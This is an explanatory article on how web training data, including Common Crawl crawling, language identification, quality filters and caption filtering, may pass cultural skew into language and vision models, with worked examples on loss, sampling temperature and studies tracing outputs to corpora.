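# Do language and vision models absorb the cultural values of their web training data?

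## What does it mean for a model to absorb cultural values?

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and vision models are programs that recognise or generate images. Both learn from enormous collections of material, much of it from the public web. Some languages, places and social norms appear in this material far more often than others, and a model may become biased towards them. A systematic bias of this kind, in a model's output or accuracy, is called cultural skew.

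*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022), which describes itself as the first study to measure cultural values in large pretrained language models, turned survey questions into prompts and checked whether the models' answers agreed with surveys of people. It assumed that models pick up societal biases from the web text they train on. That is plausible, but comparing models with surveys cannot show that the web text caused the models' answers, largely because other parts of how a model is made can also affect those answers.

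### From web pages to an assistant

A corpus is a collection of text, or of captioned images, on which developers train a model. The first and largest stage of training a language model is called pretraining. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this throughout the corpus. Nobody marks passages as true or as good advice, so the model is trained to predict an essay praising filial duty in the same way as a forum post scoffing at it.

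A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. It continues the text it is given. If that text is a letter to an advice column, the model may write the columnist's reply or more of the letter, since either could follow on a web page.

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and a common form of preference optimisation, in which it learns to prefer the better of two answers, as judged by people or another AI. Some developers then train the model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

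The stages differ greatly in scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model's initial pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens. Training the base model took about 47 days in all, and post-training took about nine. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which borrows most of the Olmo 3 post-training recipe, reports post-training on 2.1 million example answers, followed by 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

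According to an influential view that Laubrock reviews, this comparatively short final stage of training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. But a short stage can still have a large effect. In one of Laubrock's experiments, models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples to the fine-tuning data improved their judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed their judgments of chat messages. The task had nothing to do with culture, but the result is a good reason not to attribute everything an assistant says to the web pages it was first trained on.

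Vision models learn from images that developers gather from the web, along with the text that accompanied them. Recognition models learn which captions belong with which images, and image generators learn to produce an image that fits a caption. If most photographs captioned "wedding" show a white dress, the models learn to strongly associate the word with white dresses.

### Associations, knowledge, defaults and expressed values

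"Absorbing values" can mean several things, which can vary independently. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave three commercial assistants a dilemma that helps to distinguish them. An eldest child has been offered a career-changing job in another country. The parents are ageing and need regular support, which the younger siblings cannot manage alone. The community and extended family say the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents say they will be fine, though they are plainly struggling. What should the eldest child do?

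A model can absorb associations between groups of people and particular foods, names, clothes or living arrangements. In a story about an old woman, for example, it might have her live with her son if she is in Shanghai, but in a care home if she is in Hamburg. Such stories imply who looks after whom, even when the user hasn't asked for a fact or an opinion. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied simpler associations of this type in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had OLMo-7B, an earlier open model, complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably eats or wears, then searched the model's pretraining corpus for documents linking each item to each culture. By their criterion, 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items reflected a link that the model had memorised. Other items were generic, like the T-shirts that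 turned up for more than half of the cultures, or borrowed from another culture, as when the model gave Koreans the kimono. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that were mentioned often in the corpus, and none for some that were rarely mentioned.

Cultural knowledge is what a model can correctly report about a culture when asked. The ageing-parents question has a checkable answer when it is phrased as "Do people in China think that children owe their parents care?" The World Values Survey (2023), a repeated survey of values in many countries, includes the statement "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents" (as worded in *Family policy from a global perspective*). Of 3,036 respondents in China in 2018, 62% agreed strongly and another 36.2% agreed. In Germany, 47.7% agreed, 36.2% disagreed and 15.1% were in between. These figures are not weighted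 to match the population. A model that reports both results correctly shows cultural knowledge of both countries without favouring either view.

Such knowledge also does not depend on fluency in the local language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, even though they performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi.

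The dilemma names no country, so a model has to assume one or hedge. The culture it assumes is its cultural default. Advice to compare Medicare plans and assisted-living facilities, for example, would indicate an American default. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give another example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered orange, as an American would expect. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green, so the model had the knowledge but its default had hidden it.

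In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap on a larger scale. They asked 32 models questions such as what the emergency phone number is, without naming a country. In languages other than English, an average of 50% of outputs gave the answer valid for the United States. Coincidence alone would have produced 26%, because other countries sometimes share the American answer. The questions concern laws, dates and measurements, so the result covers the facts that models assume but not moral norms.

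Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring norms in *The Culture Within*. They asked three open models for advice in everyday situations drawn from profiles of 75 countries. In one situation, a guest hands the host a wrapped present, which a host in Indonesia would usually put aside to open later. When the researchers named no country, the models' advice matched the documented customs of five English-speaking countries more often than those of the other countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points.

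A model's expressed values are the judgments of good, bad or important that it gives in its answers, such as "Take the job, you are entitled to a life of your own" or "stay, your parents need you." The term doesn't imply that the model believes anything, or identify where the judgment came from. *GYROval* (2026), a test of value orientation with 225 items in English and Russian, warns that its scores describe a model's responses, not the people whose text it was trained on.

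A model could know the Chinese and German survey results exactly, assume an American family, and still advise the eldest child to stay at home. A model's knowledge of a culture is a poor predictor of its advice. When Arif and colleagues named a country and added a false statement about its customs, the share of advice that fitted the real custom fell by 32 to 47 percentage points compared with naming the country alone. Blocking the false statement inside the network restored the right answer in most cases, so the models had not lost the knowledge. A low score on a test of advice may therefore mean that a model never learned a norm or that something else in the prompt overrode it, and the score alone does not show which.

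### Countries and languages as stand-ins for culture

Researchers nearly always use a country or a language to define the culture a model leans towards. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, counted 37 that used geographical region, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. In another survey, *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8% of papers relied mainly on language, 22.2% on geography and 5% on something else. The two surveys cover different sets of papers, so the figures do not show a trend.

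Researchers use country and language as proxies for culture for practical reasons. Survey organisations interview people country by country, and software can easily sort web text by language, but web pages aren't labelled with their authors' upbringing. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) states two assumptions behind using language as a proxy: a language can represent its dominant culture, and people from a culture write mostly in one dominant language. The paper also notes limits to these assumptions. French from Senegal gets less attention than French from France, and Egyptians may well give their opinions online in English.

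A country label hides disagreement inside the country. For example, a model that affirms a duty to care for parents matches the answer of nearly half of German respondents, and a model that denies it matches more than a third. The national average is near the neutral option, which fewer than one in six chose. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues more generally that national groupings obscure ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. It criticises one benchmark for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another for treating Arabic as the mark of one "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks diasporas.

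Migrants fit the scheme worst. Suppose the eldest child in the dilemma grew up in Lagos, takes the job in Munich, and a year later asks an assistant in German whether to go home. This user counts as German by both residence and language, but neither label reflects the Nigerian family obligations that make the question hard.

Languages have the opposite problem of spanning too many places, so a finding that a model "adapts to French" may mostly mean that it adapts to France. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language in 29 countries. When they asked models questions in French, answers valid for France came up more often than they would if spread evenly across those countries, and answers valid for Haiti, Congo and Mali came up less often.

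*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) accepts that such stand-ins are to some extent unavoidable and recommends treating them as partial views of a culture. That seems right, as long as readers keep track of which stand-in a study used, since a result about Chinese-language prompts does not automatically apply to people in China.

### Resemblance and cause

Studies use two tests to find where a model's skew comes from. The resemblance test checks whether the skew looks like the corpus, and the intervention test checks whether changing the corpus changes the skew.

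Suppose an assistant keeps telling people in the eldest child's position to take the job, and its corpus holds much more advice in favour of independence than in favour of family duty. The corpus could have caused the skew, but the two would also match if the corpus had no net effect and the people who wrote or rated the example answers in post-training favoured independence. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found a stronger lean towards American answers after post-training. Some of the American default in the finished models therefore came from post-training, even though it also fits an America-heavy corpus.

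A second difficulty is that features of a corpus often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) queried commercial models in the languages of 37 countries. They chose only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, so that language and country nearly coincide. The models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. State-controlled news in the training data would explain this, but so might ordinary patriotic writing in the same languages that the state had no part in producing. The researchers call the result correlational.

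They then intervened on Llama 2 13B, an open model with relatively little Chinese in its corpus, by continuing its pretraining on added text. One version received news that the Chinese government had scripted, another received unscripted articles from state-controlled media on matching topics and dates, and a third received a random sample of other Chinese web text. Every version then had the same standard English-language post-training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of text also shifted answers in that direction, though less strongly, so part of the shift came from training on more Chinese text rather than from the scripting.

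The experiment concerns political attitudes, but the same design could be applied to the eldest child's dilemma. Researchers could further train one copy of a base model on stories and advice in which grown children stay to look after their parents, and another copy on the same amount of text in the same language about something else. They would then give both copies identical post-training and present the dilemma to each. If only the first copy's answers shifted towards staying, the stories and advice would have caused the shift.

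Even that would not show how much of the skew in an existing commercial assistant came from its corpus. Concentrated text added at the end of training may affect a model differently from the same text scattered through trillions of tokens. Waight and colleagues call their experiment an imperfect approximation. A better experiment would train many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text, but that would be prohibitively expensive.

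## Whose text and images make up the training data?

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages and the starting point for many pretraining corpora. A small American nonprofit of the same name has collected the pages since 2008 and publishes a new crawl about once a month. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of the archive.

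Before training, developers use software to sort the archive's pages by language, remove duplicates, discard pages that look like spam, pornography or poor writing, and mix the rest with other sources such as Wikipedia and books. Google made C4 this way in 2019 from a single crawl. Later examples are FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, and CulturaX, which covers 167 languages.

People's writing can be excluded at every step of building the training data. If a woman in Lagos blogs in English about looking after her parents, a model can learn from her posts only if the crawler finds them, the language software labels them as English and the filters keep them.

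### What the crawler fetches

A crawler can fetch only pages whose addresses it already has, and each crawl is too short to fetch them all. In August 2023, Common Crawl's list held about 25 billion addresses, and each crawl fetched three to five billion, according to Baack. The crawler ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher for sites that can be reached from the rest of the web in fewer links. Sites with very high scores, such as Wikipedia, appear in every crawl and contribute more pages.

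The ranking is meant to limit spam, which soon fills a crawler that simply follows links. But it also disadvantages sites that few others link to, and Baack concludes that it makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to appear. The Lagos blog, with links from a dozen friends, would be unlikely to be included. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Choosing sites by harmonic centrality instead of at random roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .ng for Nigeria) that the crawl reached.

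The crawler also runs on servers in the United States, so a site that offers several languages may send it the English version. Some publishers block it, including Facebook and the New York Times, which were blocking it from most or all of their pages by early 2024. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) suggests that corpora may tilt towards low-quality or polarised content because some news sites block crawlers and others don't.

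Web addresses give a rough picture of where crawled pages come from. In Common Crawl's figures for 2026, 29.7% of pages have a European ending such as .de or .pl, 8.9% an Asian one, 3.0% a South American one and 0.6% an African one. Another 45% end in .com or .net and could come from anywhere, down from more than three quarters in 2015. Since then, the share of pages with European endings has risen by 25 percentage points, the largest increase, while the share with African endings has risen by less than half a point.

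Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". In December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to crawl.

### Languages and their speakers

English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl in July 2026, Turkish of 1.3%, Persian of 0.7% and Arabic of 0.65%, according to crawl statistics cited in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). The English share has fallen from 45% in the crawls that *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) sampled.

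*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists each language's share of a crawl from earlier in 2026 beside its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column below gives each language's share divided by its number of speakers, scaled so that English equals 1.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Share per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
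| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 4.2 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 3.8 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 1.6 |
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 1 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.17 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

English dominates the crawl, but several smaller European languages have more pages per speaker. The languages with the fewest pages per speaker have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Tamil has 230 times as many speakers as Icelandic but only slightly more pages. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, is at the bottom of Burkert and colleagues' list with a share of 0.0001%, or about two thousand pages in a crawl of two billion.

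A language's share of the crawl can also differ from the share its speakers wrote. Burkert and colleagues note that the Philippine web is mostly in English, so Filipinos write more of the crawl than the Tagalog figure suggests. They also warn that the software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

It is hard to say how much of this imbalance comes from the web itself and how much the crawler adds. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that 20% of all web pages are in English and 19% are in Chinese. If that is right, Common Crawl doubles the English share and cuts the Chinese share to about a quarter. But nobody has a complete list of web pages to check the estimate against. The survey company W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.6% in July 2026.

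The statistics also depend on the program that identifies each page's language. Common Crawl's program can recognise 160 languages, according to Hugging Face's copy of the statistics. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reported 160 languages in Common Crawl, which suggests that the program's limit set the total. Of those, 100 were large languages with institutional support, such as use in schools or government. The count included only four of the large languages that people use at home and in the community without such support, or 3% of them.

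Newer programs recognise many more languages. FineWeb-2, the multilingual companion to FineWeb, covers 1,915 according to *DCAD-2000* (2025). But *OpenLID-v3* (2026) warns that mislabelled pages do the most damage in small languages. A thousand such pages could make up a third of the Dzongkha part of a corpus, though they would hardly affect the German part.

Language identification software can remove text written in English too. C4 kept a page only if the software gave it at least a 99% probability of being English. Lucy and colleagues tested such software in *AboutMe* (2024) and found that it could fail to recognize English from some parts of the world. A mostly English post from Lagos with some Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin might well fail C4's test.

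When a language has few web pages, a handful of publishers can supply a large part of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. Most of these pages came from outlets under government control. The shares in Russian and Chinese were only 1.0% and 0.2%, because those languages have so much other writing. Even so, Waight and colleagues found scripted Chinese state news in CulturaX. A model that learns Uyghur from FineWeb-2 learns a good deal of it from state media, whether or not those outlets reflect what most Uyghur speakers think.

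English pages also come disproportionately from a few countries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated that 51.3% of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. These figures come from an April 2019 crawl and give the locations of servers, not authors. A newspaper in Lagos or Mumbai may rent server space in Virginia because it is cheap and reliable. Indians therefore probably wrote more of C4 than the hosting figures suggest, but how much more is unknown from this data.

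### What counts as good writing

Before or after filtering, developers usually remove duplicates. If two hundred newspapers print the same agency report, the corpus may keep one copy. This stops a model from training on the same text repeatedly, but it also discards information about what people choose to repeat, such as prayers and proverbs. Researchers have studied whose writing this step removes much less than whose writing quality filters remove.

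A quality filter is an automatic rule or classifier that decides which pages stay in a corpus. Early filters were crude. C4's, for example, deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark and every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues used software to guess the dialect of C4's candidate pages and found that the word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of pages in White-aligned English. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

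Lists of banned websites cause similar problems. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that commonly used lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms. A developer who applied such a list would exclude the Lagos blog and every other blog on the same platform without checking their text.

Most developers now add classifiers. They collect examples of text they consider good, and the classifier scores other pages by how closely they resemble it, so the scores depend heavily on which examples the developers choose. OpenAI trained its filter for GPT-3 on Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested a copy of this filter on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and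 more urban areas. Its scores did not match factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

*AboutMe* extended this kind of test to the wider web. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million "about" pages, on which people and organisations describe themselves, and used them to identify the interests, social roles and locations of the sites' creators. They then ran ten filters on the sites. Some of the quality classifiers behaved more like topic filters. Social groups differ in how often they write about each topic, so a filter that keeps more software documentation than family diaries also keeps more writing from some groups than from others.

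More recent filters still select publishers as well as pages. Ostendorff scored about three million documents with ten classifiers from current open corpora and found that roughly half of the variation in scores was between websites rather than between pages on the same site. The classifiers score "quality", meaning a page's predicted usefulness for pretraining, which developers judge by benchmark results. One filter that Ostendorff examined kept a median of only 4% of pages on sites that the crawler had covered almost completely.

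Ostendorff also found that the scores depended heavily on language. The classifier behind the DCLM corpus gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005. One of the classifiers from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC scored English sites higher, with a median of 0.49, compared with 0.37 for non-English sites. Developers trained both classifiers on English examples and mainly use them on English text, so these gaps do not show how many foreign pages a corpus has lost. But they suggest that developers should not assume an English filter still measures the same thing on a multilingual crawl.

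None of these studies measured whether filters remove particular values, but filters could still change the balance between text that describes a culture and text that expresses its values. A filter that favours textbooks and encyclopaedias might keep an article explaining that many Nigerians feel obliged to support their parents, but reject a daughter's post about why she moved home. The training data would then describe the custom but contain little writing by people who follow it.

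After filtering, developers decide how often to use each source. Filtered Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens that OpenAI collected for GPT-3, but only 60% of the training mixture. Pages that Reddit users had recommended made up about 4% of the collection and 22% of the mixture. By word count, 93% of the training data was English. English's share of a raw crawl can therefore be much lower than its share of the data a model learns from.

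### Images and their captions

ImageNet is the best known of the first large image collections, which people labelled by hand. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar et al., 2017) estimated that about 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only about 3% from China and India combined.

Developers later turned to captioned images from the web, which need no hand labelling. LAION-5B, a public collection from 2022, pairs images found through Common Crawl with their alt text, the short description that a web page can supply for people who cannot see a picture. It therefore covers some sites more than others, as Common Crawl does. Of its 5.85 billion pairs, 2.3 billion have English captions and about the same number have captions in more than a hundred other languages. The software could not determine the language of the rest.

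Much alt text is useless, since it often consists of a file name or an advertisement. Developers usually score each image and its alt text with a contrastive vision-language model and discard the poor matches. Such a model gives matching images and captions similar numerical representations. LAION's builders removed about 90% of their candidate pairs this way, using OpenAI's CLIP for English captions and a multilingual version for the others.

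The filter's own training data therefore matters. Suppose someone posts a photograph of an owambe, a lavish Yoruba party, and captions it with that word. If the word was rare in the filtering model's training data, the model may give the pair a low score even though the caption is accurate. The caption "party" would be more likely to pass the filter, but a model trained on it would not learn what an owambe is.

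DataComp, a 2023 benchmark for comparing ways to select image data, offers researchers a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. The best selection in the DataComp paper, DataComp-1B, kept 1.4 billion of them. It combined a CLIP score with a filter that kept pairs with English captions and images similar to those in ImageNet, an older dataset in which nearly half the pictures came from the United States.

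In *Who's in and Who's out?*, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined which groups of people CLIP filtering removes from DataComp's pool. They used software and keywords to infer which groups the images, captions and websites were about. The filter excluded material associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some marginalised groups that were already scarce in the unfiltered pool became scarcer. The group labels are guesses, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the study shows that filtering can add its own skew to the skew already on the web.

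### What developers do not publish

All these findings come from material that researchers can inspect. OpenAI gave no information about GPT-4's training data, and Baack found that Meta gave none about Llama 2's, even though anyone could download the model. In 2024, Meta said that about 8% of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were multilingual text and the rest were general knowledge, mathematics and code, but it did not say how much came from each language. Leading developers also run their own crawlers and buy access to news archives and other private collections, whose mix of languages and writers may be quite different from Common Crawl's.

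Ostendorff points out that even developers who publish their corpora typically leave out the pages their filters rejected, so anyone who wants to know whose writing the filters removed has to rerun them on the raw crawl.

AI models generate a growing part of the training data. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, report that about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. Any cultural skew in the models that generated them could pass into Phi-4 without appearing in a count of web pages by language or country. Post-training data may contain even less cultural material, and it is often just as hard to inspect. Researchers cannot see the data that a commercial assistant's developer used, so when they compare the assistant with the web, they usually use Common Crawl or an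 open corpus.

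## How does a skewed corpus become a skewed model?

### Copying the frequencies in a corpus

During pretraining, the training program adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −log p. This is zero when the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Over a corpus of N tokens, the program lowers the average:

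L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given the tokens before it".

As an invented example, suppose a corpus contains the words "When my mother could no longer live alone, she moved into" a hundred times. In 60 cases the next word is "a", as in "a care home", and in 40 it is "my", as in "my house". If a model gives "a" the probability p and "my" the remaining 1 − p, its average loss at this point is

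−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where 0.6/p equals 0.4/(1 − p), which is at p = 0.6, so the best prediction matches the 60/40 split in the corpus. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.673 at p = 0.6, compared with 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.984 at p = 0.9. A model that gave the majority answer a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to 40 of the hundred sentences.

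The same is true for any number of possible next tokens. The average loss after a given run of text equals the entropy of the corpus frequencies, which does not depend on the model, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies.

Real models only approximate this. Few sentences of that length occur more than once, so a model has to estimate its probabilities from similar passages. Those probabilities also depend on the earlier text. If the mother in the example lives in Lagos, the relevant frequencies are those in passages about Nigerian families, and a good enough model could predict them well even if such passages made up a tiny part of the corpus. The overall split between cultures matters most when nothing in the prompt identifies the culture and the model falls back on its cultural default.

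### How sampling can enlarge a majority

Software produces text by choosing each token using the model's probabilities. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 this leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and as T approaches zero the software always takes the likeliest token, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31.

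| Temperature | "a care home" | "my house" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, two-fifths of the families in the corpus are missing from the output, even though the model learned their frequency perfectly. A modest skew in the data can therefore become a large skew in what users read.

*B-score* (2025) found a skew in GPT-4o's answers when it had the model choose a digit many times. At temperature 0, the model always gave its most likely answer. At 1.5, the highest temperature tested, it still chose 7 about 40% of the time, compared with 10% if its choices were evenly spread. Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, but it does not remove the skew in the model's probabilities.

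The two-word example is simplified, because people can express the same answer in several ways. Suppose half of the 60 care-home sentences say "an assisted-living flat" instead. The majority answer is now split between two wordings, so "a" and "an" each have a probability of 30%, while "my" still has 40%. Software that always picks the most likely token will then write "my house" every time, even though that is the minority answer.

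Lowering the temperature strengthens whichever token is ahead, which need not be the more biased one, so the measured effects of temperature are mixed. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), always taking the likeliest token raised the female share of a Qwen model's outputs only from 78.6% to 81.7%. Since that method gives one fixed answer per prompt, the model must have leaned away from female outputs on some prompts. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Nepali social stereotypes, found that agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 at temperature 0 to 0.43 at temperature 1.

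### Early evidence from word embeddings

Before chatbots existed, researchers had shown that associations in text reappear in trained systems. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from a corpus so that words used in similar surroundings get similar numbers. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology to measure such embeddings. In the original test, people sort words and tend to be quicker when the pairings match their associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones.

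The version of the test for embeddings needs no human subjects. It calculates the average cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between a word such as "rose" and a set of pleasant words, and subtracts the word's average similarity to a set of unpleasant words. It then compares the results for flowers with those for insects. According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings trained on a corpus of 840 billion words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that embeddings trained on large public corpora consistently reproduced the human biases found by the psychological test. Not all of these biases were harmless. European-American names, for example, were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, a result that *Biased Embeddings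 from Wild Data* (2018) confirmed with a different list of emotion words.

Caliskan and colleagues concluded that text corpora contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019). Their evidence about cause is better than a comparison between a modern assistant and a survey, because nobody rates the output of word embeddings or fine-tunes them on model answers. The associations had to come from the corpus and the way the program processed it. But an association between a name and pleasantness is much simpler than a judgment about what an eldest child owes ageing parents.

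### Tracing outputs to documents

Tracing a large language model's output to its corpus is harder, because a corpus of trillions of tokens probably mentions almost every common food somewhere near almost every nationality. Li and colleagues studied food and clothing in OLMo-7B's output and developed a method, MEMOED, to distinguish memorised associations from borrowed or generic ones.

They sampled 300 completions per culture for each topic, at temperature 1, and extracted the foods and garments. For each item and culture, they then searched the corpus for documents that mentioned both. A document counted as evidence of a link if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined and the two names appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text that OLMo-7B processes at once. If it mentioned the culture less often, but at least half as often as the others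 combined, the names had to be within two sentences of each other.

The researchers next gave each culture for which the model had produced the item a score, dividing the number of these documents by the number that mentioned the item at all. If one culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they classified the item as memorised for that culture. Biryani met this threshold for India, for example, but roast turkey did not meet it for any culture. For items produced for five cultures or fewer, they chose the culture with the highest score, as long as it exceeded 1/110. Items produced for six or seven cultures could not be classified as memorised, because no score among so few can be 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

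Although 46% of distinct foods and 26% of distinct garments met the test for memorisation, memorised items made up on average only 4.1% of the model's responses about food and 0.8% of those about clothing. Generic items such as chicken and jeans made up 79% and 91%. Almost all the generic garments appeared in the corpus at least a thousand times more often than the memorised ones. One would expect this from the training loss if the model had learned too little about a nationality to predict anything more specific than a shirt.

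Memorisation varied widely by culture. Memorised foods made up 42% of the responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorised food, but only 45 had a memorised garment. Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

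Li and colleagues also asked people born in eight of the countries which items were typical of their culture. Their answers agreed fairly well with the method's, especially on clothing. Among the disagreements, the method classified business suits as memorised for Japan, where they are common but not traditional.

MEMOED compares outputs with documents in much finer detail than a comparison of national averages does. But it doesn't add or remove documents, so it cannot prove that a particular group of them caused the model to write "biryani". Li and colleagues also drew their conclusions from one family of models, because few developers publish a searchable corpus.

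### When frequent names are harder

How often the name of an Arab dish or town appeared in training only partly explains how well a model handles it. The evidence comes from a series of tests that began with CAMeL, a collection of about 20,000 names of people, places, foods and other things associated with Arab or Western culture. In *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), which introduced the collection, models working in Arabic favoured Western names even in sentences where only an Arab one would fit.

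*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) expanded CAMeL into CAMeL-2, which has 58,086 names in both Arabic and English and 367 sentences or short passages to put them in. Most of the passages came from social media. In one task, a model had to pick out the town or dish mentioned in a passage. The passages were the same in both languages, so the researchers could check whether a model that failed in Arabic would succeed in English.

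In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B usually extracted Western entities more accurately than Arab ones, but the gap nearly disappeared in English. It correctly extracted 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones in Arabic, compared with 99% and almost 100% in English. For women's names, the scores in Arabic were 63% for Arab names and 77% for Western ones, and both exceeded 99% in English. Arab drinks and authors were exceptions, with slightly higher scores than Western ones in Arabic. Since the model found nearly every Arab place in English, the rarity of Arab places in its corpus cannot by itself explain its failures in Arabic.

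Naous and Xu counted how often each name appeared in mC4, a public multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl, because the models' training corpora were secret. Models did best on names that appeared between about a thousand and a hundred thousand times. They did worse on names that appeared fewer than ten times, as we would expect if models learn frequent names better, but they also did worse on names that appeared more than a million times, especially in Arabic.

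Many of the most frequent Arabic names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped", so Arabic training text contains the word in many sentences that have nothing to do with food. Lasagne has no second meaning in Arabic because it is a foreign name spelled in Arabic letters. The largest models reached only about 70% accuracy on frequent Arab place names with several meanings, while most models reached nearly 90% on frequent Arab place names with a single meaning. Accuracy was highest for the Comoros, where most place names come from Comorian and are not also Arabic words.

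Farsi, Urdu and several other languages also use the Arabic script. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for instance, matches a Farsi word for "weight". Accuracy was lower for Arab places and foods whose spellings were more common in these other languages. First names were less affected, possibly because many are also first names in those languages.

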